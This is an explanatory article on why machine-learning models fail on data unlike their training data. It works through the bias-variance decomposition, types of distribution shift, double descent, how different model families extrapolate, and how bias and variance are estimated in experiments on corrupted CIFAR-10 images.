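# Out-of-distribution extrapolation failure in machine learning: the roles of bias, variance and model complexity

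## Bias, variance and test data that differ from the training data

A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that an algorithm fits to examples. Developers normally test it on new examples from the same source as the training examples, and the usual theory of learning assumes the same source too. In practice the new data often differ, as when a hospital replaces its scanner or an ecologist applies a model of today's forests to the climate of 2080, and error tends to rise. Out-of-distribution extrapolation failure is this rise in error when the new cases lie beyond what the training examples covered, or when a pattern in those examples no longer holds.

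Statisticians divide a model's expected error into bias (how wrong its average prediction is) and variance (how much the predictions change from one training run to the next). Some kinds of unfamiliar data mostly add bias, and this bias does not vanish as models grow, so the best model for such data is simpler than the best model for familiar data. People often assume that this applies to all unfamiliar data, but it does not, so the terms need exact definitions.

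### Splitting the expected error

An algorithm fits a model to a sample of past sales so that the model can estimate a flat's selling price from its listing. The fitting usually involves chance too. A neural network, for example, starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. A different sample or seed would have produced a somewhat different model. Suppose that one flat has an expected price of 300, in thousands of euros, and that five training runs give estimates of 270, 275, 280, 285 and 290. Their average is 280, so the squared bias is 20² = 400. Their mean squared deviation from 280 is 50, which is the variance. The mean squared error of the five models against 300 is 450, the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

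This holds in general. Write f(x) for the expected output at input x, y for the output that actually occurs, h(x; T) for the prediction after training run T, and m(x) for the average of h(x; T) over all possible training runs. The error of a single run is

y − h(x; T) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − h(x; T)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products all average to zero, because y − f(x) is noise with mean zero that does not depend on the training run, m(x) − h(x; T) has mean zero across runs by the definition of m, and f(x) − m(x) is a fixed number for a given x. What remains is

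E[(y − h(x; T))²] = (f(x) − m(x))² + E_T[(h(x; T) − m(x))²] + E[(y − f(x))²]

or squared bias plus variance plus noise.

A test score averages this sum over many test points. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) writes this average separately from the average over training runs. The average over training runs uses the training distribution, and the average over test points uses the test distribution. Changing the test data therefore changes only the average over test points. The models stay the same, and so do m(x) and the variance at every x.

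If only the mix of inputs changes, the shift puts more weight on different inputs, and the added error is bias or variance depending on which is large at those inputs. If the inputs stay the same and only the right answers change, the variance cannot change. For example, if the expected price of the flat above is 330 next year, the squared bias goes from 400 to 2,500 while the variance stays at 50.

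Variance comes from both the random seed and the training sample, so the variance experimenters measure depends on which one they vary. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) separates the two parts with the law of total variance. The seed part is the variance across seeds for a fixed training sample, averaged over samples. The sample part is the variance across training samples after averaging over seeds. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. If the models differ only in their seeds, this removes the seed part but leaves the sample part. It also leaves squared bias unchanged, since m(x) is already an average.

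Published figures for "bias" also depend on conventions. Researchers rarely know f(x), so Neal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use the observed label instead, which moves any label noise into the bias term. A test set with noisier labels would then show more "bias" for reasons unrelated to the model. Some theoretical papers hold the training inputs fixed and redraw only the outputs, which, according to Yang and colleagues, tends to give larger bias and smaller variance than redrawing the whole sample. The simple three-term sum holds for squared error, while classification losses need a modified version or have none as simple.

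In neural-network programming, "bias" also means an adjustable constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, as in O'Reilly's *Understanding the role of the bias term*. This constant is unrelated to the bias that is part of a model's error.

### Kinds of shift

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. Suppose the price model's training data are last year's sales of flats between 30 and 120 square metres in one city. Other sales from the same city, year and size range are in-distribution. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it, here roughly the city's flats in that size range.

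Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays the same. A new development might fill the listings with flats of 100 square metres, each worth what it would have been worth before. The support is unchanged, and the training data still contain comparable sales, though fewer of them. A villa of 400 square metres also counts as covariate shift if the same rule links listing to price across the whole range, but no comparable sale exists, so the training data barely constrain the answer. Teaching materials use examples of both kinds. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes describe a move from half dogs and half cats to nine dogs in ten, which leaves the support unchanged, whereas Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to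 label cartoons.

The relation between input and output can change, so that the same input has a different correct output at test time. Researchers usually call this concept shift. For example, a flat that sold for 300 may sell for 330 after interest rates fall.

A model can also fail because it relied on a spurious feature, which is one that predicts the output in the training data but either does not predict it in the test data or predicts it in the opposite direction. Suppose that an upmarket estate agency handled most of the expensive flats in the training data, so that its name predicted a high price. If the agency then switches to selling cheap flats, its name predicts a low price in the test data.

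*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) measures these differences with two quantities. It assumes that some features determine the label and have a stable relation to it, and compares the remaining features z, which have density p(z) in training and q(z) in testing. Diversity shift is half the integral of |p(z) − q(z)| over the features that occur in only one of the two environments. Correlation shift is computed over the features that occur in both. For each z, the absolute differences between the training and testing probabilities of each label given z are summed and weighted by √(p(z)·q(z)), so that rare features count for little, and correlation shift is half the integral of this weighted sum. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. When they were estimated for existing benchmarks, one or the other dominated in most data sets, so a result from one benchmark may be little evidence about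 the other kind of shift.

Diversity shift is narrower than covariate shift because it requires something new, not just different proportions. Correlation shift is a change in how a feature relates to the target. In the example, the agency's name relates differently to price, although a buyer who looked at the whole listing would value each flat as before. That the full listing still implies the same value makes little practical difference for a model that relies on the name.

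### Two meanings of "interpolation"

In mathematics, interpolation usually means predicting between known points, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. Machine-learning researchers also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits its training data exactly. A model that fits its training data exactly may still have to extrapolate on the next input.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, give the everyday sense of interpolation a precise geometric definition. They count a new point as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. They distinguish this from reaching zero training loss. In high dimensions, almost no new points lie inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem they cite shows that, as d grows,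 new points go from almost always outside the hull to almost always inside it at around 2^(d/2)/d training examples. That is about 11 trillion examples at d = 100, and small colour images have 3,072 dimensions.

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lies outside the convex hull of the training images. Yet these test images are in-distribution, and networks classify them well. The appendix of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary, so a new point usually falls outside the hull even without distribution shift.

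Extrapolation is better defined by the support of the training data than by its convex hull. On this definition, a model extrapolates when an input lies outside the support, or where training examples are so sparse that they barely constrain the prediction. The convex hull definition counts both ordinary test images and cartoons as extrapolation, so it cannot explain why models handle the first and fail on the second. The support has a less sharp boundary than a hull, and nobody observes it directly, but it does reflect what a model can learn from the training data.

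### Error and model complexity

Model complexity is how wide a range of functions a learning method can fit. In the classical account, bias falls and variance rises as complexity grows. A very simple model, such as one price per square metre for the whole city, has high bias because it cannot express the real pattern, but low variance because it hardly changes from sample to sample. A very flexible model has low bias because it can follow the real pattern, but high variance because it also follows the accidents of its sample. On this account, the sum of bias and variance forms a U-shaped curve, lowest at some intermediate complexity. Models simpler than that underfit, and more complex ones overfit. Neal and colleagues trace the use of this account for neural networks to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, but point out that the paper's own network experiments did not show the rise in variance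 with size that it claimed.

In double descent, test error follows the U-shaped curve and then falls a second time as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained a simple two-layer model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept adding random features to it. Test error followed the U at first, then climbed to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit its training data exactly. Beyond this interpolation threshold, the error fell below the bottom of the U. They argue that at the threshold the model has barely enough freedom to pass through every training point, so its fit is contorted. A larger model has many exact fits available, and the training procedure picks one with small coefficients, which tends to be smooth. In a one-dimensional demonstration with 10 data points,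 going from 40 to 4,000 features cut the scaled size of the coefficients from about 695 to about 159. Yang and colleagues later found that as networks widen, bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls. Total error can therefore fall throughout, rise and then fall, or show double descent, depending on which of the two is larger at each width.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's complexity. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, describes earlier work with colleagues on trees, boosting and linear regression. When they plotted error against a measure of how many parameters the model effectively uses at test time, the double descent curve became U-shaped again.

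The same note has an example that is directly relevant to shifted data, although it involves no shift. A nearest-neighbour model predicts the average output of the k most similar training examples, and a smaller k makes it more complex. Curth simulated 100 training examples with five input variables. At the training inputs themselves, bias was lowest at k = 1, as the textbook account predicts. At new inputs from the same distribution, it was lowest at an intermediate k, because a new point's nearest neighbour never exactly matches it, and averaging several neighbours can give a closer prediction. Both bias and variance fell as the model became simpler between k = 1 and k = 10. Even with no noise in the outputs, and so no variance of this kind, an intermediate model predicted best. The rule that more complexity means less bias can therefore fail even when the test data come from the same distribution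 as the training data.

### The claim in Pichler and Hartig's review

In *Machine learning and deep learning*, a review for ecologists, Pichler and Hartig (2023) describe the classical U-shaped error curve and double descent in Box 3, then discuss extrapolation. They write that error is usually higher when extrapolating, and that overfitting is more often a problem of bias, meaning that patterns from the training data do not carry over to the test data. They add that the best model complexity is usually lower, because "the bias will not go to zero with increasing model complexity", though this depends on how similar the training and test data are.

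The accompanying figure is a schematic that plots no data. It shows error against the number of parameters for classical models and deep networks, in and out of distribution, with question marks in place of a settled answer for deep networks. The box cites only one study for its point about extrapolation, by Yang and colleagues on image classifiers. The caption also uses "interpolation" in both of its senses and treats constant training error as constant bias. Bias on test points is a separate quantity, and it kept falling with width in the networks that Yang and colleagues measured.

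None of this makes the claim wrong, and for a teaching box it is a reasonable summary. But it bundles together three statements that can be true or false separately:

- The error that a shift adds is mostly squared bias.
- Some of that bias is persistent: it stays however much training data of the same kind, or model size, one adds.
- The best model for the shifted data is simpler than the best model for in-distribution data.

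These statements do not form a chain in which each leads to the next. Suppose that a shift triples the squared bias of every model and leaves variance unchanged. All of the added error is then bias, but if the in-distribution bias goes to zero as models grow, the added error also goes to zero.

The argument for simpler models also fails, for a different reason. The best complexity is the one with the lowest total error, so it depends on how error changes with complexity. High error alone does not change which complexity is best. The table uses invented numbers for five models of increasing complexity. In-distribution, their squared bias is 16, 9, 4, 2 and 1, and their variance is 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10. Noise is left out because it is the same for all five.

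| Test data | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | 17 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Squared bias rises by 20 for every model | 37 | 31 | 27 | 28 | 31 | 3 |
| Squared bias triples | 49 | 29 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Squared bias rises by 4, 6, 12, 20 and 30 | 21 | 17 | 19 | 28 | 41 | 2 |
| Variance grows sixfold | 22 | 21 | 22 | 38 | 61 | 2 |

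In the three rows where squared bias rises, bias accounts for all the added error, but the best model stays the same in one row, becomes more complex in another and becomes simpler in the third. A rise that is equal for every model is as persistent as bias can be, yet it doesn't change their ranking, so the inference fails even when the bias is persistent. In the last row, the best model is simpler although none of the added error is bias. A familiar example is a high-degree polynomial that swings wildly beyond its data points.

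Let D(c) be the error that the shift adds at complexity c. If D is rising at the complexity that was best in-distribution, a slightly simpler model does better on the shifted data; if D is falling there, a slightly more complex one does. This holds whether D consists of bias or variance. The better direction depends on whether the shift adds more error to flexible models than to rigid ones, for instance because the flexible models rely more on a spurious feature.

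In the study behind Box 3, Yang and colleagues attributed most of the accuracy drop on shifted images to bias. They observed that deeper networks had less bias and concluded that making networks deeper might help.

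## When bias remains however large the model or the data set

Making a network deeper can reduce bias only if the bias comes from the network's limited flexibility. Bias can also come from training data that lack examples of some inputs or record a relation that has since changed. Suppose the model is flexible enough, and the data ample enough, that the average prediction matches the training relation wherever training inputs occur. Any squared bias left on the test data must then come from inputs where the relation has changed or inputs that never occur in training. This bias persists because neither a larger model nor more training data of the same kind adds information about the changed relation or the missing inputs.

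The argument is sound when the relation between inputs and outputs changes. When the inputs never occur in training, it is sound only if the training data also leave the function undetermined at those inputs, which is true for only some classes of functions.

### Splitting the test bias

Write f_train(x) for the expected output at input x in the training setting, f_test(x) for the expected output in the test setting and, as before, m(x) for the prediction averaged over training runs. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, let the training sample, the seed and the training settings vary between runs. They assume that m(x) differs from f_train(x) by at most a small amount ε at every input that can occur in training. They consider this realistic for a network with enough parameters to fit its data, a large and representative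 training set, and sufficiently long training. They also leave out label noise. The squared bias, averaged over test inputs, is then

∫_shared (f_test(x) − f_train(x))² p_test(x) dx + ∫_unseen (f_test(x) − m(x))² p_test(x) dx + O(ε)

Here p_test is the density of test inputs, and O(ε) is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as ε. "Shared" inputs can occur in both training and testing, and "unseen" inputs can occur only in testing.

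This follows from writing the gap at a shared input as [f_test(x) − f_train(x)] + [f_train(x) − m(x)]. Squaring the gap gives the squared change in the relation, the squared in-distribution bias, and twice the product of the two brackets. If the change in the relation is bounded, the terms containing the in-distribution bias are at most of order ε. At an unseen input, f_train(x) is undefined, so the gap can't be split this way and m(x) stays in the formula.

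The integral over shared inputs measures how much the relation between inputs and outputs has changed between training and testing, weighted by how often each input occurs in testing, and does not depend on the model. The choice of method matters for the integral over unseen inputs because the model enters into that integral.

If ε is not small, the in-distribution bias and the product also affect the squared test bias. In the earlier example, the average estimate for a flat was 280 while its expected price rose from 300 to 330. The squared bias of 2,500 consists of 900 for the change in price, 400 for the in-distribution bias and 1,200 for the product. If the price had fallen to 270, the product would have been −1,200 and the squared bias only 100, compared with 900 for a model with no in-distribution bias. When the relation changes, a better fit to the training relation can therefore increase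 test bias, but only when the two errors happen to have opposite signs.

The split between seen and unseen inputs is also less sharp in real data. If training inputs follow a normal distribution, every number can occur, so no test input counts as unseen. Yet a sample of a million will almost certainly contain nothing beyond six standard deviations. Predicting at an input that far from the mean is extrapolation in practice, because m(x) would approach f_train(x) only with a sample far larger than anyone will collect.

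### Four cases

Under covariate shift inside the training support, the bias can vanish if the model class contains the true relation. The relation is the same and no test input lies outside the support, so both integrals are zero and only the in-distribution bias remains, reweighted by the test inputs. If the test density is at most C times the training density everywhere, the squared bias on the test data is at most C times the squared bias in-distribution, so it goes to zero whenever the in-distribution bias does. For example, if flats of around 100 square metres become five times as common in the listings, and no other kind of flat increases by a larger factor, the squared bias is at most five times as large.

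The result is different when the model class is too small. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line. With unlimited data, least squares gives the line y = x − 1/6, whose mean squared error is 0.0056 on the training inputs. On test inputs between 0.9 and 1, its error is 0.015, while the line y = 1.9x − 0.902 would have an error below 0.000001. The best line therefore depends on where the test inputs lie, and more training data only bring the fit closer to the line that is best for the training inputs. A more flexible class that includes quadratic curves removes the bias on both sets of inputs, because it contains the true relation. Weighting each training example by the ratio of test density to training density also helps. In this example, that means fitting the line only to the tenth of the data between 0.9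 and 1, which removes most of the bias but raises the variance.

When the relation between inputs and output changes, a more flexible model and more data from before the change cannot remove the bias this causes. In the example of the flat, a more flexible model and more of last year's sales can raise the average estimate from 280 to 300. This removes the 400 and the 1,200 from the squared bias but leaves the 900. Only sales from the new year, or an assumption about how prices have moved, can remove the 900.

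As training data accumulate, a method's average prediction at an input outside the support converges to a value that depends on how the method extends the training relation. Bias remains at that input unless the true relation happens to continue in the same way.

### How different models continue beyond the data

In a hypothetical example, flats of 30 to 120 square metres sell for 5,000 euros per square metre, and three models have to price a villa of 400 square metres.

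A decision tree splits the range of sizes at thresholds and predicts the average training price in each interval. It makes the same prediction for every size above the highest threshold, so it predicts about 600 for the villa, the average price of the largest flats. Averaging many trees also gives a constant prediction above the highest threshold in any of them.

A Gaussian process treats the outputs at different inputs as jointly normal, with correlations that a function K (the kernel) specifies. For noise-free data, its prediction at x is

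μ(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − μ(X))

where X and y are the training inputs and outputs, and μ is the prior mean, the modeller's guess before any data. With the most common kernels, K(x, X) falls to zero as x moves away from the data, which leaves only μ(x). If the modeller set μ to the average training price of 375, the villa's estimate will be near 375. Kernels that do not fade with distance, such as linear or periodic ones, continue differently.

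Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero when its weighted input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so the network as a whole is made up of linear pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any ray from the origin. For a direction v, f((t + h)v) − f(tv) tends to β_v·h as the distance t grows. The training data affect the slope β_v but not the linear shape. If size is entered as a deviation from the average flat, the network can learn the price per square metre and extend it to 2,000 square metres.

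The data on sales of flats would fit equally well whether price keeps rising with floor area at the same rate or levels off at 600 above 120 square metres.

| Model | Estimate for the villa | Error if the true price is 2,000 | Error if the true price is 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 600 | −1,400 | 0 |
| ReLU network | 2,000 | 0 | +1,400 |
| Gaussian process | 375 | −1,625 | −225 |

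More flat sales would change none of these errors by much.

The theorem about ReLU networks applies to infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent in tiny steps, but Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to these networks' predictions outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

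A network can fail to extrapolate even a linear target. According to a second theorem in the same paper, the network learns such a target everywhere if the training inputs cover all directions from the origin. When the experimenters held one input constant, or restricted some inputs to negative values, errors outside the training data became much larger. In networks whose units square their input, two layers extrapolated a quadratic target well but four did not, because stacking such units produces polynomials of higher degree.

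Networks for images and text often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight data sets and measured how easily a simple classifier could tell each shifted test set from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. That constant was usually near the best prediction that ignores the input, which is the average output under squared error or the overall class frequencies for a classifier.

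They trace this behaviour to how unfamiliar inputs produce internal activations that overlap less with the directions to which the trained weights respond, and so shrink from layer to layer. The constants that units add to their weighted inputs then dominate the output, and these constants alone give nearly the best answer that stays the same for every input. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network.

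The straight lines and the constant answers probably arise because the inputs depart from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues scale inputs up along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues rotate images, add noise and change their style, which alters an image's pattern more than its overall magnitude. A constant answer is usually biased, but a developer can choose the constant. Kang and colleagues train networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant answer is then to abstain, so the networks abstain more often on unfamiliar inputs.

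### Whether training data can determine the function elsewhere

Statisticians usually hold that regions without data carry no information, so any guarantee there needs added assumptions. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, take this as their starting point. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate it with the sine curve and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

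x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π the two differ by about 1% at most. At 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Such candidates are harder to tell apart when there is more noise or less data. Let ε_W be the root-mean-square difference between two candidates inside the training window, n the number of examples and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee picking the right candidate with a probability above Φ(√n·ε_W / 2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With ε_W = 0.01, σ = 1 and 100 examples, the limit is 0.52, hardly better than tossing a coin. With a million examples, it is practically 1. The bound therefore explains why small or noisy data sets leave the question open, but it does not show that the question would stay open with unlimited data. Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge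 that the data identify the sine when there is no noise.

Bias can remain with unlimited data only if two possible functions agree on the whole support of the training data and differ outside it. If any function is allowed, such pairs always exist, because one can add to any function a smooth bump that is zero on the support and rises outside it. No such pair exists among analytic functions, which a power series describes around every point, because two of them that agree on an interval agree everywhere. Whether the data determine the function outside their support therefore depends on which functions one considers possible.

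*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) derives error bounds from this for holomorphic functions (analytic functions that extend smoothly to complex inputs). Training inputs are spread evenly over a box where every variable runs from −1 to 1. Test inputs may lie anywhere in a larger box, where variable i runs from −ω_i to ω_i. With m noise-free examples, the largest error in the larger box falls roughly as m^(1−1/p), where p is between 0 and 1. The error falls faster when p is smaller.

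The smoothness of the function limits the size of the larger box. If ω is the same for every variable, one of the conditions is

(ζ^(2/p−1) − 1)·B < E, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

E is a fixed allowance, and B adds up coefficients that are small for variables in which the function is very smooth. If the error falls roughly as 1/m, p is 1/2. Extending the box by 10% then requires B to be below 0.36E, and doubling it requires B to be below 0.02E. Within these limits, bias outside the support vanishes as training data of the same kind accumulate, which contradicts the argument for persistent bias. However, the theorem covers only networks from families that can imitate polynomials. In low dimensions, extrapolation can converge as fast as approximation inside the training box only by amplifying noise exponentially.

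Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on the sine function between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% in that interval but 155.9% between π and 3π, even though the sine is analytic and noise-free data from the interval therefore determine it everywhere. When they gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs in place of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs map each x to a point on a circle, and the training data already covered the whole circle. This is an extreme form of help, since sin x is also the function the network had to learn.

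A pre-trained model can already have such a preference. TimesFM, a forecasting model, extrapolated the sine from raw values with an error of 8.9%. Given values from the Taylor polynomial instead, it still predicted something close to a sine, with an error of 99.8% relative to the polynomial.

Accuracy within the training range also did not reliably identify the right coordinates. In 300 data sets simulated from a sine function, cross-validation within that range chose sine and cosine coordinates 81.3% of the time and polynomial ones otherwise. Validation on a strip just beyond the range chose correctly every time. A little data from outside the training range can therefore settle the choice of coordinates when more data from within it would leave the choice uncertain.

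In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) propose that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it represents the mechanism that generated the data exactly. A ReLU network approximates a curve with straight pieces. When a piece of width h joins two points on the curve, the error along it is about h²/8 times the curvature, so narrower pieces reduce the error without eliminating it. Beyond the data, the outermost piece continues indefinitely in a straight line. In one experiment, a network with twelve hidden units learned y = x² from 5 and then from 150 examples. Its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints it used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of the breakpoints within the training range.

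The rule explains why ReLU networks do well on linear targets, which a straight piece can represent exactly. But it is too strong as a claim about all extrapolation. The polynomials of Adcock and colleagues only approximate their targets, yet their error goes to zero in a box larger than the training box. The rule is more plausible for extrapolation to any distance, where small errors in the fitted form can grow.

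### Building the missing structure into the model

A modeller who knows how the relation continues can build that knowledge into the model to make up for the missing data. Xu and colleagues show this with graph neural networks, which apply the same small network at every node of a graph and combine the results from neighbouring nodes. One way to find shortest paths is to repeatedly set each node's distance to the smallest value of "neighbour's distance plus length of the connecting edge". If the architecture takes the minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear, so a ReLU network can continue it correctly. With suitable structure and training data, such networks predicted well on graphs with unseen sizes, shapes and edge lengths. A network that also has to learn the minimum can approximate it inside the training range, but nothing ensures that the approximation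 holds outside it.

To extrapolate well, a model needs both suitable inputs and a suitable form. Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of planets from their distance to the star and the star's mass. They trained on 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars and tested on 481 planets farther out. A network given the raw inputs had an error of 79.0% on the distant planets. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of its quantities, and linear regression on the logarithms had an error of only 3.8%. A flexible network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, because it did not continue the linear relationship beyond the training range.

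Less specific knowledge can help too. In the same study, a classifier of tissue images from three hospitals scored 0.754 on a held-out hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Re-rendering every image with the same stain colours raised the score to 0.984. Standardising the colour channels of each image worked equally well, so the improvement did not require a physical model of staining.

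Symmetry is another form of structure. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Wang (2026) trained models to predict motion from a restricted range of orientations. One model was built so that its internal representation and prediction turned with the input. A short proof shows that if the world has this symmetry, the model's relative error must be the same at every orientation. In three dimensions, the error of an unconstrained network grew about seventeenfold at unseen orientations. The symmetry does not guarantee low error, and on the same task the symmetric model's error was about 0.43, where 1 corresponds to predicting no change. These were small experiments by a single author, although the proof does not depend on their size.

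Under some assumptions, data on single causes determine the effect of combinations. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, consider training data in which only one input at a time is active, as when each drug has been tested alone. In their model, part of the random variation enters before the nonlinear step, as in g(βx + noise). The spread of the outputs then reveals g at points that the inputs alone would never reach. If the output also rises or falls steadily with the noise, and some further conditions hold, the single-drug data determine the response to every combination of doses within the tested ranges. This does not follow with ordinary noise, which is added after the nonlinear step.

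For rare extremes, Engelke and colleagues use the result that, for most common distributions, the excess of a variable over a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, which has two parameters. They can then use moderately large observations to make estimates for values larger than any in the sample. Lowering the threshold reduces variance because there are more observations to estimate from, but it increases bias because the approximation is worse.

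All these methods depend on the accuracy of their assumptions. Aguilar and colleagues tested partly wrong structure on periodic functions of several inputs. The error outside the training range was 0.008 with the correct sine and cosine coordinates and 0.554 with none. With a frequency that was 10% off, it was 0.258, so an approximate rule still helped. In another test, where four inputs acted jointly, supplying correct coordinates for only some of them raised the error from 0.353, with no structure, to between 0.503 and 0.599. In-distribution accuracy did not reveal the wrong frequency, since it was slightly better with that frequency than with the correct one.

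### The convex-hull objection

All of this assumes that one can tell which inputs the training data cover. That assumption is in doubt because nearly every test point in high dimensions has been found to lie outside the convex hull of the training points.

Even if images vary in only a few ways, new images can still fall outside the training hull. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, points along a one-dimensional curve needed exponentially more training data to stay inside the hull as the curve wound through more dimensions. The researchers also tested learned features instead of pixels, using a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the training hull, but this fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30, out of the network's 512. They conclude that lying inside or outside the hull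 does not indicate how well a model generalises.

The sine experiment shows that this conclusion does not carry over to the support. With raw inputs, the test points between π and 3π lie outside the hull of the training window. With sine and cosine coordinates, all points lie on a circle. The hull of finitely many points on a circle is a polygon, and the rest of the circle lies outside it. Both versions therefore count as extrapolation under the hull criterion, although the error is 155.9% with raw inputs and 0.3% with sine and cosine coordinates. Under the support criterion, only the raw version counts as extrapolation, because the test inputs fall outside the support in raw form and inside it on the circle.

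The hull can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by including points that are far from all the training data. If the training inputs lie between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3, their hull includes 0, even though no training input is near it.

A test point's distance from the convex hull of the training set is more informative than whether it lies inside the hull. CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the training hull, and they still do if the pixels of all the images are shuffled at random. But the real test images lie much closer to the hull than the shuffled ones, according to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, because groups of similar training images form a surface near them. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the hull to tell interpolation from extrapolation, but concedes that computing it becomes "ultimately useless" once there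 are more dimensions than data points.

The support also depends on the choice of coordinates, and so does the integral over unseen inputs. Ramé and colleagues suggest measuring it between learned features instead of raw images. If pre-training gives photographs and drawings of dogs similar features, and those features still distinguish dogs from cats, a drawing is no longer an unseen input for a model trained on the photographs.

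## Measuring how much of the added error is bias

Squared bias and variance are averages over all possible training runs, but experimenters can carry out only a few. Yang and colleagues estimated both from pairs of networks trained on separate data, and found that bias accounted for most of the extra error on corrupted photographs. Ramé and colleagues conclude that variance dominates when the inputs are unfamiliar. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups varied different things between training runs and because bias can rise more than variance even when both rise.

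### Estimating bias from pairs of networks

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Yang and colleagues split them at random into two halves and trained a ResNet34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on each half. They repeated this with two more random splits, which gave them six networks at each width they tested, from an eighth of the standard width to four times it.

These networks minimised squared error, rather than the logarithmic loss image classifiers usually train on, because squared error splits into squared bias and variance. The error on an image is the squared distance between the network's ten class probabilities and a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the other nine.

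Suppose that two networks trained on separate halves give the lists of probabilities p_A and p_B for the same test image, and that y is the correct list. The variance estimate is half the squared distance between the two predictions:

variance ≈ ½‖p_A − p_B‖²

Subtracting this from the average of the two squared errors gives the squared bias. Multiplying out the squares shows what is left:

squared bias ≈ (p_A − y) · (p_B − y)

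The dot means multiplying the two networks' errors class by class and adding up the products. Error that both networks make therefore counts as bias. If one of the networks is exactly right, all the error on that image counts as variance.

Suppose there are three classes, the correct list is (1, 0, 0), and two networks predict (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0). Their squared errors are 0.08 and 0.72, which average 0.40. Subtracting the variance estimate of 0.16 gives a squared bias of 0.24. The squared error of the average prediction, (0.6, 0.4, 0), is 0.32, which is too high because averaging two networks removes only half the variance. A single image gives a very rough estimate, so the researchers averaged over the whole test set and all three splits.

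Yang and colleagues' estimates of bias and variance were stable. Between two separate parts of the data, bias differed by 0.65% and variance by 3.15%, averaged over network widths. But these estimates are for networks trained on 25,000 images. Bias and variance were both higher with 10,000 or 2,500 images, so both would probably be lower with all 50,000.

### The result on corrupted photographs

The researchers then tested the same networks, without retraining them, on CIFAR10-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to CIFAR-10 images. Both squared bias and variance rose, and bias rose more. The increases matter here because bias was already larger than variance on the clean images, so its larger share of the total error would not show that it caused most of the added error. Yang and colleagues report these results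 only as curves, so they give no exact percentage for bias's share of the increase.

Some of the rise in bias may be unavoidable, because the bias measured here includes label noise. Ordinary labelling mistakes should largely cancel out when we compare bias on original and corrupted photographs, since a corrupted photograph keeps the label of the original. But heavy blur can remove the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. No model could then reliably recover the label, and the resulting error would be counted as bias even though it is noise.

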